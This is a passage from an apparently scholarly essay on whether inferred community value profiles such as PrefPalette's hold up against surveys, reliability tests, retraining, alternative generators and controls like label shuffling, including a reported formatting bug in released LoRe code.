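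The survey also left out length, formatting and refusal language, which were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as the text measures of the seven attributes were. A questionnaire about abstract values would miss influences like these, just as PrefPalette's list leaves out accuracy.

People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. However, their ranking of the seven abstract attributes did not predict how they weighted length. A survey meant to check the weight on verbosity in r/AskHistorians should therefore ask whether members want longer answers, rather than how much they value thoroughness.

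It is unclear how far these findings extend to communities. Participants had a median of six conversations, which Chen and colleagues found was too few to estimate individual weights well, although people did differ in stable ways. Adding personal information improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everybody's choices combined. A forum provides thousands of comparisons, so its weights should be less noisy, but they also average over people who may want different things.

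### Should a survey be the standard?

When a survey and a profile conflict, the survey may be the one that is wrong. PrefPalette's developers chose votes because people may give socially acceptable answers when asked about their tastes. People also have limited insight into their own judgements. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that the weights people report only partly match the weights recovered from their judgements, as Chen and colleagues recount. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people explain their judgements with plausible theories about what should have mattered. In a later experiment, people gave reasons for choices they had not made.

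This is a serious objection to using surveys to find out what causes votes. To test whether members reward length, for example, it is better to vary length in an experiment than to ask them. The objection is weaker for claims about values. Schwartz defines values as beliefs about what is desirable, and people's considered answers are evidence of those beliefs even if they don't always vote accordingly.

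The wording of the survey still matters, because asking people what they value is different from asking what their community values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore answer a 21-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values twice, once for themselves and once for most people in their culture. The two profiles were similar but not identical. Yao and colleagues warn that perceptions of a community can exaggerate its most visible norms, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in what people personally value.

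A member of r/RoastMe might likewise say that the forum values cruelty but that they personally do not. They may upvote an insult because they enjoy it or because it fits the forum's purpose. A study that claims to measure what members value should use their answers about their own values. It would be useful to also ask what they think the forum values, because votes that matched only those answers would suggest that the profile describes local customs.

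The choice of respondents can matter nearly as much as the choice of community. In the Asian study, the average distance between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. Having language models answer in place of members is not a safe solution, because the simulated answers were closer to what people thought their culture valued than to what they personally valued, and varied less than real people's answers.

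General questionnaires also poorly predict which values people prioritise in specific situations. Yao and colleagues asked participants to select and rank the values that guided their answers to concrete questions, such as whether neighbours should press one another to save electricity in a heatwave. The order of a pair of values in a participant's own questionnaire matched this ranking about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Priorities depended on the topic. Conformity had more weight than self-direction in questions about law and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but much less in questions about personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361).

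A language model sorted participants' chosen values into Schwartz's ten categories, and errors at that step could have lowered the 53 per cent. Community averages might also agree better than individual answers do. But if people's questionnaire answers barely predict their own priorities in a given situation, we shouldn't expect those answers to match a forum's votes closely. The weights could then describe the votes accurately despite agreeing weakly with surveys, but the weak agreement would count against reading them as values that hold across situations.

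People's preferences between answers may have little to do with their values. Yao and colleagues classified the reasons PRISM participants gave for preferring some answers over others in conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4 per cent of the feedback mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7 per cent mentioned helpfulness and 29.5 per cent factuality. People can be wrong about their reasons, and someone may find an answer helpful partly because they agree with it. But if the stated reasons are even roughly right, a profile built only from value attributes would leave out most of what people were judging.

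### A matrix for two values and two methods

A proper comparison would check that each weight agrees with the right survey answers and not with others. Campbell and Fiske's table of correlations does this, and two values are enough to show how it works. Suppose a researcher has a profile for each of many forums and has given members a questionnaire about tradition and stimulation. The correlations across forums, with invented numbers, might be as follows:

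| | Profile: tradition | Profile: stimulation | Survey: tradition | Survey: stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile: tradition | (0.70) | | | |
| Profile: stimulation | −0.20 | (0.70) | | |
| Survey: tradition | **0.32** | 0.05 | (0.60) | |
| Survey: stimulation | −0.05 | **0.30** | −0.25 | (0.60) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, and those in bold are convergent correlations. The convergent correlations in this example are modest, but each is well above the correlations between different values measured by different methods (0.05 and −0.05). That pattern would support the names given to both scores. If the profile's tradition score also correlated 0.30 with survey answers about stimulation, the score might instead reflect something general about the forums, such as how lively their discussions are.

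The correlation of −0.20 between the two profile scores would be hard to interpret, because attention weights share a fixed total, so a higher weight on one attribute tends to lower the others. It would also be a mistake to put the raw weights into this table, because they don't show whether an attribute raises or lowers a comment's score. If a forum of atheists punished traditional comments, tradition could have a large weight in the profile and a low score in the survey, and the two measures would appear to disagree even though both were accurate. Signed contributions avoid this problem because they include the direction of the effect.

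### How many forums a good test needs

Low reliability limits how strongly two measures can correlate, and it shrinks weaker correlations in the same proportion:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of profile × reliability of survey).

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.6), or 0.32. Noise alone causes this drop, so a reader who saw 0.32 might think the profile is worse than it is.

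Noise also raises the number of forums a study needs. A researcher needs 29 forums to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5 per cent threshold, but about 73 if noise lowers the correlation to 0.32. The 45 forums on which Li and colleagues reported accuracy would give only about a 59 per cent chance of detecting the lower correlation, but they have votes from 680 forums.

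Surveying 73 forums with 15 respondents each, the minimum that Weld and colleagues used, would require 1,095 people, fewer than half the number who took their survey. The researcher would have to recruit from those 73 forums instead of accepting respondents from thousands.

Adding forums is also more efficient than adding respondents to each forum. If 15 people per forum give a reliability of 0.6, 30 would give 0.75, and the observed correlation would rise to 0.36. The study would then need only 58 forums, but 1,740 people.

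Discriminant evidence requires a larger sample. In the invented matrix, survey answers about tradition correlate at 0.32 with the profile's tradition score and at 0.05 with its stimulation score. Showing that the first correlation is stronger would take roughly 235 forums, or about 3,500 respondents.

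## Would a second sample or a second model give the same profile?

A survey of 73 forums would be large enough to test the profiles only if the profiles' reliability were about 0.7, and that figure was an assumption. Li and colleagues do not report how much PrefPalette's weights change when the model is retrained. If verbosity ranked first in r/AskHistorians in one training run and politeness ranked first in the next, we would learn little about the forum's members from either ranking.

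### Stable accuracy and stable weights

PrefPalette's accuracy hardly depends on its random start. Across three training runs, the standard deviation was 0.11 percentage points in r/AskHistorians, and the largest in any listed forum was 0.66, in r/ProgrammerHumor. Each run also produced a set of weights, but Li and colleagues don't report whether the top attributes were the same in all three. They publish only one ranking per forum and don't say whether it comes from one run or all three.

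Stable accuracy doesn't guarantee stable weights, because different weights can give the same predictions. An attribute's contribution to a score is its weight times the product w_p · hᵢ. Suppose this product is the same for politeness and empathy in every comment. Then their weights affect the score only through their sum, so a run that gives politeness 0.3 and empathy 0.1 makes the same predictions as a run that gives them 0.1 and 0.3. The two profiles would still disagree about which attribute the forum values more.

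Accuracy is much less stable over time. As noted above, PrefPalette's accuracy falls from 84.9 per cent to 69.3 per cent on posts from January 2023, which doubles its share of errors. Li and colleagues conclude that the attributes make the model more robust to such changes, but PrefPalette's drop of 15.6 points is almost the same as the 15.7-point drop for ValueScope, which has no attributes.

The tastes of 45 communities probably didn't change that much in a month. New topics could explain part of the fall. Li and colleagues also say they collected their data in January 2023, so the newest comments may have had less time to gather votes. Whatever the cause, a fall in accuracy doesn't show whether the weights would change. To find out, a researcher would have to retrain the model on the later votes and compare the two profiles.

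### Measuring a profile's reliability

The simplest test is to divide each forum's threads into two random halves, train a model on each half, and compare the profiles. It is better to divide threads than pairs of comments, because pairs from one thread can share a comment, and the halves would then not be independent. Suppose the two weights on tradition correlate 0.6 across forums. Each model had only half of the data, so the reliability of a profile from all of it should be higher. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates it as

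2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75.

A researcher can also draw threads at random with replacement, retrain, and repeat this perhaps twenty times. If verbosity ranked first in r/AskHistorians in nineteen of the twenty profiles, its rank would be fairly secure. Retraining on the same threads from new random starts would show how much of the variation comes from the training process alone.

A standard error computed from the comments can't replace retraining. It treats the trained model as fixed, so it leaves out the main source of doubt, which is how much the weights would change if the model were retrained. For example, if an attribute's weight has a standard deviation of 0.05 across 20,000 comments, the standard error of its average is only 0.0004, even if retraining would shift that average by much more.

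A profile can change over time for good reasons, so profiles from different periods need a separate comparison. Li and colleagues have votes from all of 2022, so they could fit one model to January to June and another to July to December. If these two profiles agreed less well than profiles fitted to two random halves of the year's votes, something about the forum had probably changed, such as its topics, its voters or their tastes.

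It also matters what a researcher correlates. Here are three of the nineteen weights from two imaginary forums, each with two training runs:

| Attribute | Forum A, run 1 | Forum A, run 2 | Forum B, run 1 | Forum B, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Humour | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Power | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Stimulation has more weight in forum A than in forum B in the first run and less in the second, even though the weights from the two runs correlate 0.97 within each forum. That correlation is high only because stimulation has a large weight in every forum and power a small one. PrefPalette's published profiles have a similar pattern, so a claim that one community cares more than another about an attribute needs evidence that the differences between forums on that attribute are consistent from run to run.

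### When people change their own answers

Even a perfect model would give different profiles if people chose differently on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people's choices change. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the number of people who depended on them. Each session had 60 pairs, and people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

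In the larger study, people were over 99 per cent consistent on three pairs of patients where almost everyone agreed. On three controversial pairs, they departed from their usual choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer to a repeated pair. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests they weren't being careless. They were also less consistent when the weights fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores, and someone with stable priorities could still change their answer to such a close call.

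Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and checked how often two models would pick the same patient across all possible pairs:

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| A simulated person who always follows one rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

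In the table's simulated-person row, models of different sessions disagree about 12 per cent of the time even though the person always applies the same rule, because 60 choices are too few to recover that rule exactly. For real people, the disagreement is only 7 to 9 points higher. Without the simulation, a researcher might have attributed the whole 20 per cent to people changing their minds. The comparison isn't exact, since the simulated rule uses one feature at a time and real people's rules may be harder to fit. The table also compares the models' predictions rather than their weights, and the weights could agree less well.

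A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), did compare the weights. The 404 people analysed, who had each completed at least three sessions, changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated how much each feature mattered to each person in each session, then added up the squared changes from one session to the next. Several people's weights shifted significantly. Some people seemed to use fewer features as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a considered change of mind but ignore a change caused by tiredness, and that choices alone are poor evidence of which kind of change has occurred.

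Random changes by individuals should mostly cancel out across a forum's many voters, so a community's profile could be more stable than any member's. But some changes may not be random. The inconsistent annotators, for example, gave lower harm ratings on average.

### A model that separates shared and individual preferences

*Reward Basis Decomposition*, which allows negative weights, contains the most thorough stability tests of a model of this kind. It builds on *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which describes each user's preferences as a weighted mixture of a few scoring rules that all users share. In LoRe, each user's weights are non-negative and sum to one.

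Both methods start with a reward model that someone else has trained, which converts a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, e. In Eldagla and colleagues' experiments, the list has 4,096 numbers. Each scoring rule is a direction v, another list of the same length, and the rule's score for an answer is v · e. User u's score for the answer is

r_u = Σₖ w_uk (vₖ · e).

Eldagla and colleagues split the user's weights into two parts:

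w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

All users share the weights w̄, and δ_u is how user u's weights differ from w̄. Training learns the directions, w̄ and every δ_u together, using the Bradley–Terry loss plus penalties that keep w̄ and δ_u small. A researcher can then set every δ_u to zero to see how well w̄ predicts by itself.

### Why the individual weights are not unique

Suppose two scoring rules give an answer the scores a and b, and a user's weights on them are 3 and 1. The user's score for the answer is 3a + b. Now replace the second rule with one that gives the score b′ = 3a + b. The same user now has weights of 0 and 1, because 0 × a + 1 × b′ = 3a + b. Every prediction is the same as before, but the weight on the first rule has gone from 3 to 0.

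The same replacement works for any number of rules. If V is the table whose columns are the directions, and R is any invertible matrix, we can replace V with VR and the weights w with R⁻¹w. The score stays the same because it depends only on the product of the two, and (VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw. The penalties in Eldagla and colleagues' model also depend only on this product, so training doesn't favour any of these equivalent sets of weights over another. They therefore don't interpret individual weights, and report only the shared direction, V w̄, and each user's complete direction, V(w̄ + δ_u).

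This argument doesn't apply directly to PrefPalette, because Li and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each attribute, and the weights must be non-negative and sum to one. Tradition therefore can't be freely mixed with humour and still be labelled "tradition". But overlapping attributes can cause a milder version of the problem, as the example of politeness and empathy shows, and the experiments with altered attention weights also produced the same outputs from different weights.

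### How stable the shared direction was

Eldagla and colleagues tested the shared direction on Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries compare chatbots' answers. They used data from 941 people who had each made at least 100 comparisons. They compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions with this many dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

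| What differed between the models | Average cosine | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, with training stopped after 1,500 steps | 0.82 | 68.0% |
| Random start, with 10,000 steps | 0.9999 | 68.1% |
| Division into training and test data | 0.86 | 67.9% |
| Two separate halves of the users | 0.37 | 67.0% and 67.2% |

After 1,500 training steps, accuracy varied by only 0.06 points between random starts, but some pairs of directions had a cosine similarity as low as 0.68. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have thought the model had converged. Longer training almost completely removed the differences in direction, while raising accuracy by only 0.2 points.

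The figure of 0.86 may overstate the model's stability, because different divisions of the same data share many training examples. Directions learned from separate halves of the users, which share no examples, had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores for new pairs correlated at 0.92. The last row shows accuracy on the same test pairs when they are scored with the direction from the other half of the users and with the direction from their own half.

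Two models can give similar scores even when their weights point in different directions. Suppose one model scores answers as a + b and the other as a − b, so that the cosine between their directions is 0. If a and b are uncorrelated and the standard deviation of a is ten times that of b, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.98. The models would rank almost all answers alike, even though b raises the score in one and lowers it in the other. The least reliable weights in a profile are therefore likely to be those for attributes that vary little in the data, as power and security may on Reddit.

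A sample from another source changes the results even more. The shared direction from PRISM had a cosine of 0.03 with the one from Community Alignment. The PRISM direction was 59.8 per cent accurate on Community Alignment's pairs, compared with 70.5 per cent for that dataset's own direction and 63.6 per cent for the original reward model. *What's in My Human Feedback?* reports a similar contrast in terms people can understand, with Reddit users preferring informality and jokes and PRISM annotators disliking them. Because the people and tasks differ, the contrast doesn't mean that either result is unreliable, but it limits how far a profile from one setting can describe people in another.

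### What the individual weights added

The shared direction improved on the original reward model by about 3 percentage points on Community Alignment, but the individual parts added nothing measurable. When Eldagla and colleagues set every individual part δ_u to zero, accuracy changed by 0.07 points, well within the variation between runs. The individual parts still didn't help when they removed the penalty on individual differences or looked only at users with more than 200 comparisons. For 60 new users, fitting an individual part to five comparisons was 1.2 points less accurate than using the shared direction alone, and fitting it to fifty was 0.5 points less accurate.

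These users may not differ in ways that matter for the choices they made, or the method may be unable to detect their differences. To test the second possibility, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with known likes and dislikes, who judged the same 1,200 answers. At least two users disagreed about which answer was better in 37 per cent of the distinct pairs. A single direction for everyone was 52.2 per cent accurate, while each user's own fitted direction was 91.1 per cent accurate.

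They also planted preferences in PRISM's real data. They chose a direction, removed any existing preference along it, and made one group of users favour it and the other oppose it. With about as many comparisons per user as in the real data, users' own directions were 87.7 per cent accurate, compared with 57.3 per cent for a shared direction. Accuracy had been near chance before the planting.

The method can therefore find individual differences when they are large and take this form, although it matched only about half of the artificial users to their own planted direction. Eldagla and colleagues note that real differences might be weaker or encoded differently, so their result doesn't show that people have no individual preferences. They tested two datasets and one reward model.

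On the same Community Alignment data, however, *What's in My Human Feedback?* reports that separate weights for each annotator improved predictions. Those weights applied to a set of interpretable, subjective features, whereas Eldagla and colleagues' method had to find directions among 4,096 numbers. Choosing the features first may make small differences easier to detect. This would help PrefPalette, which also starts from named attributes.

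### A formatting fault that produced 98 per cent accuracy

Eldagla and colleagues ran the LoRe code that Bose and colleagues had released, to compare it with their own method. Its accuracy on new pairs was about 98 per cent, which is implausibly high for predicting people's tastes. The code stored the chosen answer as plain text and the rejected one as a list, so the model received a rejected "Yes, it is" as ['Yes, it is'], with brackets and quotation marks. The model could identify the chosen answer just by checking for brackets.

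Once both answers had the same format, accuracy fell to about 59 per cent, no better than the original reward model. The fault had also made all the scoring rules converge on a single direction, the one that detected the list format.

The published LoRe paper gives an accuracy of 71.0 per cent on PRISM, not 98, compared with 62.5 per cent for a single model of all users. Eldagla and colleagues, citing private correspondence with the LoRe team, report that the fault also affected the published accuracies, but it is unclear how much of the 71.0 per cent depends on it. In the corrected comparison on Community Alignment, LoRe was 99.5 per cent accurate on its training pairs but only about 61 per cent on new ones, so it had largely memorised the training data.

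Reliability tests would not have detected the formatting fault. The data would have contained the same brackets with every new random start, new sample and later month, and the model would have picked them up each time. The weights might have been almost perfectly reproducible without measuring anybody's preferences.

### A second generator and a second base model

A profile also depends on the language models that researchers use to build it. To find out what their shared direction rewarded, Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of answers that differed in one concept, such as confidence. They used the difference between the average "high" answer and the average "low" answer as the direction for that concept. Li and colleagues similarly used Llama's rewrites to define PrefPalette's attributes.

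They then gave identical instructions to a second language model and compared the results for six concepts:

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |

The two directions for each concept have an average cosine of 0.67 across the six concepts, or 0.85 without repetition. For repetition, the cosine is weakly negative, although the text from both models looked correct on inspection. A study could therefore conclude that people like repetition or dislike it depending on which model wrote the examples.

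The usual check, which compares two halves of one model's examples, would not have revealed this. When Eldagla and colleagues ran it, the directions from the two halves had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99, even for repetition. PrefPalette's predictors have passed only this kind of single-model check, since Llama wrote both their training and their test pairs.

The model that researchers train on the preferences can also affect the profile. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models built from either Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every possible one-word answer. Models built from Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built from Gemma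 gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference was medium-sized, and it also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data.

One-word answers are an unusual test, and PrefPalette trains on millions of votes, which may reduce the influence of the base model's leanings. But Llama models generated PrefPalette's rewrites and are the base for its attribute predictors and preference model. If Llama is biased towards achievement or stimulation, retraining PrefPalette from a new random start won't reveal it, but retraining it from Gemma might.

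### Controls for PrefPalette

Researchers could adapt several of these checks to PrefPalette:

| Control | What the researcher does | Result that would suggest an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled votes | Randomly swap the winner and loser in half of the pairs, then retrain | The profile looks much the same |
| Swapped forum labels | Deal two forums' threads at random into two invented forums, then retrain | The invented forums' profiles differ as much as the real ones |
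| Planted preference | Change the votes so that funnier comments usually win | The weight on humour doesn't rise |
| Second generator | Have another language model write the rewrites, then retrain the predictors | The top attributes change |

Shuffling the labels is especially important for PrefPalette because its weights always sum to one, so even a model that had learned nothing would produce a profile. When Eldagla and colleagues shuffled the labels in Community Alignment, accuracy fell to chance (49.8 per cent), but the overall size of the shared weights hardly changed (1.136 before and 1.124 after), so the drop could not have been detected from the weights alone. If r/RoastMe kept its large weight on directness after a shuffle, the weight would probably reflect how people write there rather than what they vote for.

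The timing of the shuffle also matters. In LoRe, shuffling the labels before the formatting step added the brackets would have exposed the fault, because accuracy would have stayed near 98 per cent on meaningless labels. Shuffling them afterwards would have broken the link between brackets and winning, and accuracy would have dropped to chance, as it would if nothing were wrong.

To plant a preference for humour, the researcher should have people judge which comments are funnier. If the researcher used PrefPalette's own humour scores, the test could succeed even if those scores measured something other than humour. It would also be worth planting a dislike of humour in a second copy of the data. Because PrefPalette's weights have no sign, the weight on humour might rise in both copies.
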